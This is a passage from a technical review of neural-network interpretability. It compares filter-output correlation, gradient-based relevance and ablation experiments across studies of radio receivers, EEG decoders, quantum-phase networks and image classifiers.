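Their derivation assumes that features covary near the chosen input as they do in the whole dataset, which requires a fairly wide neighbourhood. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the features would be nearly uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the covariances would be proportional to the weights and the method would again assign importance to the suppressor. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the method generally produced fewer false positives than its competitors on a benchmark of 40,000 artificial images. Computing correlations separately for each regime is a much cruder way to make them local, and the choice of range could matter there too.

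### What the network uses and what its features are related to

One objection is that an explanation of a model has to report what the model uses. A suppressor affects the prediction, so leaving it out misrepresents how the network works. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend this view for most uses of explanation methods, but argue that the right choice of method depends on the purpose. They compare two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values are computed by changing a feature without letting related features change with it, while observational values account for the relationships between features.

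In their first example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's model. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking gave credit to features that the model hardly used.

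The second example is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug, where the researcher cares about the biology and not about any particular model. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

In a third test, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features in the model, while the interventional values gave it none. Filter-output correlation does the same as the observational values when it assigns 0.71 to a filter whose readout weight is zero. This violates the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that can never change the output receive no credit.

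Researchers disagree about whether such indirect credit is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some welcome it and others find it paradoxical, and points out that each approach has drawbacks. Observational scores require a model of how the features depend on one another, while interventional scores require the network to make predictions for combinations of features that may never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two ways of defining a feature's absence agree only when the features are independent. Features in a network with redundant filters are not independent, so the two definitions disagree there.

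Part of the disagreement is over the word "use". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a model which cancels a disturbance perfectly has an output that doesn't depend on the disturbance. In the network that computes F₁ − F₂ = s, if a sample had more grains and were otherwise the same, both filters' outputs would rise by the same amount and the predicted stress would stay the same. Setting the second filter to zero would change the predicted stress. The network uses that filter so that its prediction won't depend on the number of grains. The paper makes the same point about hiring, where a model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from other features.

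The two sides are answering different questions about the filters. Covariance and correlation with the output show which filters measure something related to the prediction and, if the network is accurate, to the real stress. An engineer could use these statistics to choose which grain properties to put into a simpler formula. Weights and the effects of removing filters show which filters the readout depends on, which matters more to someone who wants to shrink the network or find out why it failed on a new alloy.

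*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied researchers reword statements about how a model's prediction varies with a feature as statements about the real outcome. With filters, the claim can change twice. "This filter correlates with predicted stress after yield" can become "the network relies on this filter after yield", and then "this property of the grains controls plastic flow". The correlation supports only the first statement. The second requires evidence about the readout, and the third requires evidence about the metal.

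## Comparing filters across operating conditions in other scientific networks

Researchers outside mechanics have also studied whether a network uses different filters under different conditions. Their networks process radio signals, brain recordings and snapshots of quantum experiments. Some researchers scored filters by gradients, which depend directly on the readout, and others used correlations.

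### Scoring the filters of a radio receiver

A radio signal between moving vehicles arrives by several paths at once, and the receiver has to estimate how this has distorted each frequency before it can read the data. In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) examined a convolutional network that makes this estimate, under the three simulated propagation conditions it was trained on and three others. The conditions differ in how far the echoes lag behind the direct signal and in how much motion shifts the frequencies.

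The network has five blocks of 256 filters, or 1,280 in all. The score for a filter's output A at one position is

R = |A| · |∂φ/∂A|,

where φ is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs. The gradient ∂φ/∂A is the rate at which φ changes with A, so the product estimates how much φ would change if A were zero. For each condition, the researchers averaged the scores over 52 positions and 500 stretches of signal. This is cheap, because one forward and one backward pass through the network score every filter at once.

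The estimate assumes that φ changes linearly. If a network's only output is wA, then φ = w²A² and the score is 2w²A², twice the true change. The score also reflects the size of the output rather than its accuracy. Suppose the network outputs (1, 1), and one filter contributes 0.1 to the first number and −0.1 to the second. The two effects on φ approximately cancel, so the filter scores zero even though removing it would change the prediction.

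### What the three categories contain

Within each block, the researchers ranked the filters separately for each condition and sorted them by quartile:

| Category | Rule | Filters | Share | Share the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Top quarter under all six conditions | 305 | 23.8% | 0 to 25% |
| Condition-specific | All other filters | 743 | 58.0% | 50 to 100% |
| Redundant | Bottom quarter under all six conditions | 232 | 18.1% | 0 to 25% |

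The number of universal filters is close to the maximum of 320, and the six rankings are nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between conditions. If the rankings were unrelated, a filter would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of being in the top quarter of all six, and we would expect less than one universal filter in the whole network.

At least half the filters must be classed as condition-specific whatever the network does, so the 58 per cent is not evidence that most filters specialize. Even a filter that ranks exactly in the middle under all six conditions counts as condition-specific. Ngorima and his co-authors leave the interpretation of these filters to future work.

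"Redundant" also has a different meaning here. A filter is redundant if it has low relevance under every condition, whereas in earlier sections it was redundant if other filters could reproduce its output. Two exact copies with large readout weights would both be universal under this definition, and a filter with a unique output would be redundant if later layers hardly used it. The 18.1 per cent is therefore not comparable with the counts of overlapping filters by Safaai and colleagues or Casper and colleagues.

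### Before and after the skip connection

Each block adds the result of its convolutions to a copy of its input, which reaches the sum through a skip connection. (In the first block, a small convolution resizes the input before the addition.) The categories above use the scores after the addition. Ngorima and colleagues also scored the convolutions' own output, before it joins the rest:

| | After the addition | Before the addition |
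|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between conditions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Top 50 filters per block shared by all six conditions | 95.6% | 44.8% |
| Universal filters | 305 | 161 |
| Redundant filters | 232 | 196 |
| Filters specific to one family of conditions | 15 | 211 |

Across the 1,280 filters, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of only −0.15, so the rankings of filter importance at two points in the same block are almost unrelated.

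The formula helps explain this. Where the ReLUs let the signal through, the gradient is the same before and after the addition, so the scores differ only in the size of the activation. If earlier blocks supply 5 and this block's convolutions add 0.1, a gradient of 1 gives a score of 0.1 before the addition and 5.1 after it. Most of the higher score comes from earlier blocks. For the same reason, filter-output correlation would depend on whether it is measured before or after the addition.

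The scores before the addition give the regime idea some support. They divide the six conditions into two families of three, with average correlations of 0.95 within one family, 0.98 within the other and 0.65 between them. Each condition that was new to the network closely resembles one from training, which may be why the network handles it. But neither the delay nor the frequency shift explains the grouping, and six conditions are too few to establish that the families are real. Engineers already knew the metal's regimes when they looked for matching filters, whereas the regimes these filters suggest have not yet been identified.

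### Relevance as a guide to which filters to keep

If the scores identify the filters that the network needs, keeping the highest-scoring ones should preserve its accuracy. The researchers kept 96 filters in each block, set the convolutional output of the other 160 to zero, and trained the remaining weights for another 60 passes through the data. They left the skip connections alone. They repeated this three times for each way of choosing filters:

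| Filters chosen by | Increase in error | Approximate rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 0.18 dB | 4% |
| Taylor importance, a related gradient score | 0.27 dB | 6% |
| Random choice | 0.37 dB | 9% |
| Relevance after the addition | 0.49 dB | 12% |

Relevance came last, losing 0.31 dB more than choosing by size of weights and 0.12 dB more than random choice. The first gap is well beyond the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.14 dB), but the second is about as large as that variation. The test also put relevance at a disadvantage, because it ranked filters by their scores after the addition and then removed what they contributed before it. Scores from before the addition might have done better, but the researchers did not try them. The extra training also let the remaining filters compensate for the removed ones, so the result is better evidence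 about how to compress a network than about which filters the original network relied on.

The categories were more useful for choosing the network's width. Since about 82 per cent of filters were not redundant, Ngorima and colleagues trained new networks with 210 filters per block instead of 256. These had 32 per cent fewer parameters, and their error was 0.16 dB higher on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero over five runs.

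That success is partly due to the choice of quartiles. At most a quarter of the filters can count as redundant, so the lowest number the rule could give was 192 per block. Networks with 160 filters lost only 0.58 dB, which the researchers found by training them rather than from the scores.

The same kind of score worked much better for choosing inputs. A network trained on the most relevant fifth of its inputs had an error 2.67 dB lower than one trained on a random fifth. Choosing inputs by gradient alone worked about as well as using the product, but choosing them by magnitude alone was much worse than choosing at random. A large activation is therefore weak evidence of importance, at least at the input. The researchers suggest that inputs carry different information, whereas filters in this network are largely interchangeable.

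### Correlation maps for brain recordings

Correlation has been used for longer in networks that analyze electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, trained networks to tell whether a person was moving the left hand, the right hand or the feet, or resting. Earlier research had shown that these movements change the strength, or power, of brain rhythms in certain frequency bands, so the researchers could check whether the network had learned to measure this power, which was already known to be useful.

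For every filter, they correlated the output with the power in each frequency band at each electrode, measured over the filter's receptive field. They averaged the absolute correlations over the filters in a layer, then subtracted the same average for an untrained network. The deeper the layer, the more the resulting scalp maps resembled maps of how band power differs between movements.

The subtraction is a useful precaution because even a filter with random weights passes some frequencies better than others. In *xEEGNet*, Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025) found that training hardly changed the first-layer filters of ShallowNet, a popular EEG network. If one of those filters correlated with a brain rhythm, the correlation would be real but not learned. The same check would be easy for the polycrystal curves, which came only from trained networks.

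These maps show which inputs activate a filter, not how its output varies with the prediction. Schirrmeister and colleagues also point out that the maps cannot separate correlation from causation, so the team added random noise to the strength of every frequency at every electrode in each recording and measured how the network's score for each movement changed. After 400 rounds, they correlated the noise with the changes in score. Accuracy on the altered recordings stayed above 99.5 per cent of its original level, which suggests that the noise had not made the recordings unrealistic.

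For a linear network, it is easy to see what the noise achieves. If the noise added to feature b is δ_b, the prediction changes by Σ_b w_b δ_b. The noise terms are independent, so their covariances with one another are zero and only one term remains:

Cov(δ_a, Δŷ) = w_a Var(δ_a).

A filter's score no longer depends on the weights of overlapping features. In the toy network, adding independent noise of equal size to the two pooled features would give correlations of 0.89 and −0.45 with the change in prediction. The ordinary correlations were 0.94 and 0.65, which did not show that the second filter's weight was negative.

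Removing the overlap also brings back the problem with weights that Haufe and colleagues described. In one map, higher alpha power on the right side of the head raised the network's score for the right hand. Schirrmeister and colleagues warn that this does not mean alpha power rises there when people move their right hand. The network may be using the right side to cancel noise that both sides share, as a suppressor does.

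Later studies used these perturbation maps to compare tasks. *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* (2017) reports that in two tasks, networks that detected errors depended most on signals from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error. The maps differed in places, and one task's map showed an additional response at the back of the head. *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals* (2017) studied people watching robots and found that the most informative moments had no obvious relation to simple features of what they saw, so a map can locate the signal a network uses without explaining it.

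### Weak correlations that add up

A single filter's correlation may reveal little, as a recent EEG study shows. In *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026) trained networks with 40 filters to recognize imagined movements. Correlations between individual filters and band power centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.20 for recordings from 22 electrodes and 0.24 to 0.27 for three. Yet a linear regression on all the filters together recovered band power well, explaining around 80 per cent of its variance for one electrode and band.

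These findings are compatible because filters that each correlate weakly with band power can together explain much of its variance. When the filters are uncorrelated with one another, the share they explain together is the sum of their squared correlations with band power, so forty filters with correlations of only 0.14 could explain 40 × 0.14² ≈ 0.78 of the variance. A researcher who inspected them one at a time might conclude that the network ignored band power. This fits a general remark in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) that a single filter in a trained network does not typically match a single human concept.

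Dixen and colleagues also compared networks that applied their first convolutions in one step or two. The two designs were equally accurate, and band power could be recovered equally well from both. But with 22 electrodes, they differed markedly in which recordings they represented as similar. Recovering the same information from two networks therefore does not show that their filters correspond.

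One way around the problem is to fix what each filter measures. Zanola and colleagues gave their network seven filters, one for each frequency band, and kept them fixed during training, so each had a known meaning in every training run. The network distinguished two kinds of dementia from healthy controls with a median accuracy 1.5 percentage points below ShallowNet's, using 168 parameters instead of more than 30,000. This approach requires knowing the useful features in advance.

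### Filters across a phase transition

Quantum experiments are a closer parallel to yielding, because researchers can change the settings gradually and watch a system pass from one phase to another. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, trained networks on snapshots of atoms in a grid, each with its spin up or down. The network has several small branches, each of which processes a different arrangement of neighbouring spins. They prove that a branch's pooled output is always a weighted sum of averages of products of spins, which are known physical quantities. A regression on those quantities therefore identifies exactly what the branch computes.

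In one experiment, a penalty on branch outputs left only one branch active, and it measured the average spin. Its output changed sharply about 1.1 microseconds into the experiment, reflecting a gradual loss of alignment among spins that had nearly all pointed the same way. In simulations of similar grids, magnetic order appears later, between 2.6 and 3.2 microseconds. A bend in a filter's curve shows that something changed, but a researcher needs to know what the filter measures before naming the regime.

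Another experiment produced a real example of a filter that correlation could miss. One active branch measured the average spin in a particular direction, and the readout mainly used the square of that average. After the transition, the average spread out over positive and negative values. If it is 0.5 in some snapshots and −0.5 in others, its square is 0.25 in both, and its correlation with the prediction can be near zero even though the spread helps the network recognize the phase. Cybiński and colleagues found the squared term by fitting a formula to the network's decisions. Including it removed a 3 per cent disagreement between the formula and the network near the transition.

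They also caution that many sets of branches gave nearly the same accuracy, so the simple set that the penalty selected is one of many that work.

Schlömer and Bohrdt (2023), in *Fluctuation based interpretable analysis scheme for quantum many-body snapshots*, compared temperatures instead. They trained a network to distinguish colder from warmer snapshots of a simulated magnet, using products of up to four spins. To find which products mattered, they retrained the readout with an L1 penalty and gradually relaxed the penalty. The weight on pairs of spins moved away from zero first, and accuracy rose at that point from about 50 to 85 per cent. A correlation with the prediction would not show that pairs are sufficient for the task, as this result does, but the result does not show how the original readout combined them.

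### Gradient scores and correlation on the same cases

None of these studies scored the same filters by both activation times gradient and correlation with the prediction. The small examples from earlier sections make a comparison possible. Here the gradient is that of the prediction itself, and the score is the average of |F| · |∂ŷ/∂F| over the inputs:

| Filter | Correlation with prediction | Activation times gradient |
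|---|---|---|
| Toy network's first filter, weight 4 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Toy network's second filter, weight −2 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Copy of the first filter, weight 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Suppressor in F₁ − F₂ = s | 0 | Above 0 |
| Either filter in (F₁ − 1)(F₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Filter that always outputs 3, weight 2 | Undefined | 6 |
| Inactive filter | Undefined | 0 |

The gradient score detects the suppressor and the two interacting filters, and it gives a score of zero to a copy that the readout ignores, so it is the better guide to what the readout uses. But it depends on how training happened to split the work between copies, and it gives a high score to a filter whose constant output could be replaced by a bias. Taking absolute values also hides whether a filter raises or lowers the prediction. Correlation is still better for finding which filters measure something related to the outcome.

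Comparisons between regimes also depend on where the operating condition enters the network. A new propagation condition changes the radio network's input, so a filter's score may change because the filter responds differently, because later layers use it differently, or both. In the polycrystal networks, a sample's pooled features are the same at every strain. If an engineer computed |F_a| · |∂σ(ε)/∂F_a| at each strain, a filter's score could change only through the gradient. Stress grows with strain, so the filter's share of the total score would be more informative than the score alone. A change in that share at yield would be direct evidence, which the correlation curves cannot provide, that the readout had begun to weigh the filters differently.

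## Removal experiments: whether a correlated filter is a needed one

Correlation and gradient scores don't change the network, so neither directly shows what would happen without a filter. The copies and suppressors in earlier sections showed that a filter's correlation doesn't always match how much the network needs it, but those examples were built to be extreme. Only removal experiments on trained networks can show how well correlation usually predicts the damage from removing a filter. Researchers have disagreed about a closely related question since 2018.

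### Selective filters and overall accuracy

Some filters in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the network depends more on these filters than on others. They measured a filter's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

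where μ_max is its average pooled feature for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A filter that averages 0.9 for ships and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Like filter-output correlation, this score compares pooled features with the category, but it uses the true category instead of the network's prediction.

They then removed filters one at a time and recorded the rise in test error. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and this rise was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise error less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a small dense network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. Scoring units by mutual information, which also gives credit for information about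 several classes, gave similar results.

Morcos and his co-authors concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They did not measure selectivity for simpler features, such as edges, and left open whether the result would extend to those features.

### Damage to particular classes

Removing a filter that helps with only a few classes can have little effect on overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing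 the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

In the same study, the researchers computed Pearson's r between each filter's output and the predicted probability of every class, and kept the highest value for each filter. Removing filters with a higher r did less damage to overall accuracy but more to the class that suffered most. The correlations also helped to predict which class that would be. A simple classifier fitted to the filters of three networks named the worst-hit class correctly for 38 per cent of the filters in two other networks, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among the 365 classes.

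The largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero even if a removal only changes a few predictions at random. To check this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of filters, each a single direction in the space of the layer's outputs. These removals did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single filters did, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the greatest change in accuracy for any class after removing it, so selectivity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation is negative because a larger loss of accuracy is recorded as a lower number. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that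 some units mattered to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. A filter's correlation with one output helps somewhat in predicting where its removal will do harm, but is a poor guide to the overall harm. For a network that predicts a stress curve, the equivalent precaution is to record the error at each strain, since an average over the whole curve could hide the effect of removing a filter that matters only near yield.

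### Comparing filters within one layer

Part of the original result may come from mixing layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained dense networks and removed units cumulatively, starting with those that had either the most or the least information about the class. This information was a poor guide to importance across the whole network, but within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the more informative units generally did more damage.

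These findings are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three units in an early layer have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them causes 5, 6 and 7 points of damage, while three in a later layer have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, higher scores go with more damage, yet the correlation over all six units is −0.76. The later layers in these networks had more informative units but also appeared to have more redundancy, so removing any one unit did less damage.

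This doesn't fully explain the convolutional results, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and still found the negative relationship in the early ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship within layers when using it. Still, researchers should compare filters by their correlation with the output within one layer.

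### Training a network without selective filters

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, considered single-unit removal unreliable. Removal shows how losing a unit affects a network whose other units learned to work with it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. They instead added a term to the training objective that could raise or lower the average selectivity of all filters, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

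Reducing selectivity lowered test accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it. In ResNet18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25 per cent at the strongest setting on Tiny ImageNet. Reducing selectivity in individual filters also reduced it in the most selective weighted sums of filters, so it had not simply moved from one to the other.

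This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective filters. It doesn't show that an existing network can do without the ones it has, since a network trained under the penalty learns a different solution. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that examining class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". But an engineer with a trained network may still want to know which filters it depends on, and removing filters is still the obvious way to investigate.

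### When either of two copies looks dispensable

As an earlier section showed, removing one of two copies of a filter from a linear readout changes the prediction by an amount that depends on how training split the weight between them. In a classifier, removing one copy may not change the label. Suppose a network labels an image "edge" when 2F₁ + 2F₁′ is greater than 1, where F₁ and F₁′ are copies. If both equal 1, the sum is 4. Removing one copy lowers the sum to 2, so the label stays the same, and a researcher who removes one filter at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the sum to 0 and changes the label.

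Philosophers call this overdetermination. On the counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If two causes are each sufficient, the effect would still happen with only one of them missing, so the test misses both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this problem by relying on removal and similar interventions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that a component is not shown to be unimportant just because removing it does no damage.

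Two experiments show the effect in trained networks. Amjad and colleagues studied a layer of 500 units in which 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy. Yet they had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout on randomly labelled digits. These networks tolerated removals up to roughly the fraction of units that dropout had zeroed during training, then deteriorated quickly. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a network needs only enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training. Removing several filters together is the natural remedy, but it raises the problem of how to divide the credit among them.

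Mueller describes another difficulty with removing filters in early layers. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. In the same way, an early filter can affect a later filter, and the later filter can affect the prediction, even though removing the early filter leaves the prediction the same. The removal correctly shows that the prediction doesn't depend on the early filter, but it doesn't show how the later filter works.

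Later filters can also partly cancel an earlier one. If a filter adds 4 to the prediction directly and a later filter subtracts 1.5 in response to it, removing the first filter lowers the prediction by only 2.5. Researchers have often described such results as the network repairing itself. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the later filter was already counteracting the first at a fixed strength, and that the removal only stops it from doing so. On either account, the drop in the prediction underestimates the first filter's direct contribution.

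### When zero is an unusual value

Removal can also exaggerate a filter's importance. If a filter always outputs 3 and has a readout weight of 2, it carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero lowers every prediction by 6. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may create a combination of values that never arose in training.

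In the toy network, F₁ outputs 1, 2, 3 and 2 for the four images, and its weight is 4. Setting its output to zero changes the predictions by 4, 8, 12 and 8, for a mean squared change of 72. Replacing the output with its average of 2 changes them by 4, 0, 4 and 0 in absolute value, for a mean squared change of 8. Both replacements remove all the information in the filter, so the difference of 64 comes from choosing zero, which would be the correct value only for an image with no falls in brightness.

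For a linear readout and squared error, the average is always the least harmful constant. In other networks, Li and Janson find the best constant by gradient descent. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences in which it has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing and 33 per cent as much as the average, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

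That figure may not apply to convolutional filters. When Morcos and colleagues compared zeroing a filter's output with replacing it with its average in CIFAR-10 networks, zeroing did less harm. A likely reason is that filters followed by a ReLU often output zero. A filter that outputs 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest has an average of 1, which it never outputs. Filters that are nearly always active, as some in the polycrystal networks may be, are more like the toy example. Trying both replacements takes little extra work, and if the results differ greatly, the damage reflects more than lost information.

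A more demanding control is a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied this control to whole blocks of an image classifier. They measured the loss of accuracy when they replaced a block's output with its average, and again when they shuffled the same change among the block's channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 points. The test can detect a real difference, since in an older model, DeiT-Small, some removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions. For a single filter, the equivalent would be to apply the same change to another filter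 in its layer.

### Scoring relevance and replaceability separately

Safaai and colleagues, whose counts of near-duplicate filters appear in the earlier section on redundancy, ran the most direct test of whether a correlated filter is needed. In the same ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks, they gave each filter one score for its relation to the task and another for its relation to the rest of its layer.

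Task relevance is based on the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If r is the correlation between a filter's pooled output and the margin, its relevance is

−½ ln(1 − r²).

The formula gives 0.14 for an r of 0.5 and 0.83 for an r of 0.9. It rises with the absolute value of r, so it ranks filters exactly as the absolute correlation does. The margin uses the true label, but using the predicted class instead hardly changed the ranking (the rank agreement was 0.99). Relevance is therefore close to the absolute filter-output correlation, except that the researchers pooled each filter's output before batch normalization and the ReLU.

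The removal experiments used two scores for a filter's relation to its layer. Input capture is ½ ln(1 + v/v₀), where v is the variance of the filter's output over patches of the input and v₀ is the median variance in its layer. Peer overlap applies the relevance formula to the filter's correlation with every other filter in its layer and averages the results. Peer overlap relates more directly to whether another filter could replace this one, because two identical filters with large outputs would both have high input capture even though either could replace the other.

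The rank correlation between relevance and input capture was about 0.7 at random initialization but averaged 0.01 within layers of the trained networks. Peer overlap was also nearly unrelated to the task, correlating at about 0.05 with a score that ranks filters almost exactly as relevance does. A filter's correlation with the output is therefore almost useless for predicting whether its layer contains substitutes.

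Safaai and colleagues explain how relevance and input capture can separate by treating a filter as a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. Let w be its weights, Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs and c the inputs' covariances with the margin. The change in weights that raises input capture fastest points along Σw. The one that raises relevance fastest points along

c − (b/D)Σw,

where b is the covariance of the filter's output with the margin and D is the variance of that output. Subtracting a multiple of Σw removes much of what the two directions would otherwise have in common. In the ResNet-18 runs, they stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training.

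The near-zero correlation with input capture calls for some caution, because input capture depends on the scale of a filter's kernel and relevance doesn't, since batch normalization cancels that scale. In one check, the researchers rescaled the kernels and 99.9 per cent of the predicted labels stayed the same, but the rankings of filters by output variance before and after rescaling had an agreement of only 0.26.

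Relevance also depends on which output the researcher chooses. Replacing the margin with the score of the correct class alone gave a very different ranking of filters, with an agreement of 0.23. Estimating the information each filter carries about the margin, without assuming a linear relationship, gave rankings whose average rank correlation with the correlation-based ones was only 0.02 to 0.10. Either Pearson's r misses much of what individual filters contribute or the information estimate is too noisy to rank them. Both are reasons not to read much into a filter's exact place in the ranking.

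### Removing 2,720 filters one at a time

The researchers then sampled 2,720 filters from shallow, middle and deep layers, removed each one without retraining, and measured how much the network's loss rose. To test whether the rest of the layer could compensate, they fitted a regression that reconstructed the removed filter's output from eight other filters in its layer, and ran the network again with the reconstruction in its place. If removing a filter raises the loss by 0.010 and the reconstruction reduces that rise to 0.003, the reconstruction has reversed 70 per cent of the increase.

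Among removals that raised the loss by more than 0.001, reconstruction helped in 84.3 per cent of cases and recovered a median of 68.7 per cent of the damage. For removals that raised it by more than 0.005, those figures were 89.9 and 79.9 per cent. Much of a filter's apparently unique contribution is therefore available from its neighbours. The network doesn't use this information unaided after a removal, because its later weights are still set to use the missing filter's output. Reconstruction supplies the information in the form those weights need, as merging two copies does.

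Reconstructing a filter also returns it to its usual level, so some of the recovery may come from avoiding an unusual zero. But that doesn't explain all of it, because recovery was greater when the eight filters predicted the missing one better. Reconstruction quality had a correlation of 0.42 with the share of damage recovered, compared with 0.23 for task relevance. Among filters of similar relevance, reconstruction quality still had a correlation of 0.22 with recovery, while the correlations for input capture and the remaining differences in relevance were about zero.

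Predicting how much damage a removal will do is much harder. Ranking filters by low input capture had an average correlation of only 0.125 with low damage. Adding a measure of how well a few other filters could explain each one raised this to 0.171. Between filters with the same input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 130,400 filter measurements, input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8 per cent of the variation in damage within layers, compared with 2.5 per cent for weight size alone. Safaai and colleagues call the effects "modest but consistent", which seems right, since replaceability does influence removal damage but the scores leave nearly all of the variation unexplained.

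### Removing many filters at once

They also removed 10 to 95 per cent of the filters and briefly retrained the remaining network after each removal. The results below summarize how much accuracy the networks kept as their computation shrank, and higher numbers are better. Local scores use input capture, peer overlap or both, while task scores use relevance and measures of the information that pairs of filters carry about the margin.

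| Filters chosen by | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.774 | 0.611 | 0.564 |
| Best task score | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.464 |
| Size of weights | 0.454 | 0.706 | 0.420 |
| Taylor importance | 0.402 | 0.600 | 0.442 |

The best local score beat the best task score by 7 to 10 points on all three networks, and by an average of 8 points in 11 other combinations of network and dataset. On VGG-16, however, keeping the filters with the largest weights beat the local scores by almost 10 points.

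A supplementary comparison, over a slightly different range of network sizes, included random choice:

| Filters chosen by | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Random choice | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Best task score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |

Choosing filters at random worked about as well as the best task score on ResNet-18 and better than both kinds of score on VGG-16. It also worked slightly better than gradient relevance in the radio receiver. These results count against identifying needed filters by their relation to the output. But the task scores don't test correlation on its own, and, as in the radio study, retraining makes these results weaker evidence about the original network than the single removals.

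Safaai and colleagues present their work as support for the distinction between relevance and replaceability, not as a universal pruning method. They acknowledge that their strongest evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, that their formulas only approximate the information in each filter, and that they looked for substitutes mainly within the same layer. In ConvNeXt-T, a newer design, relevance and input capture were somewhat more closely correlated (0.15). The pruning results also depend on how much the network is retrained. After one method removed half the filters from a larger network, quadrupling the retraining raised accuracy from 21.5 to 45.9 per cent.

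### A pilot with less overlap

If relevant filters can be unneeded because they overlap with others, training a network to have less overlap might bring relevance and need closer together. In a pilot, Safaai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a penalty on average peer overlap in up to six layers. The stronger of two penalties reduced overlap from 0.103 to 0.034. If every pair of filters were equally correlated, their correlation would have fallen from about 0.43 to 0.26. Accuracy was 77.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent without the penalty.

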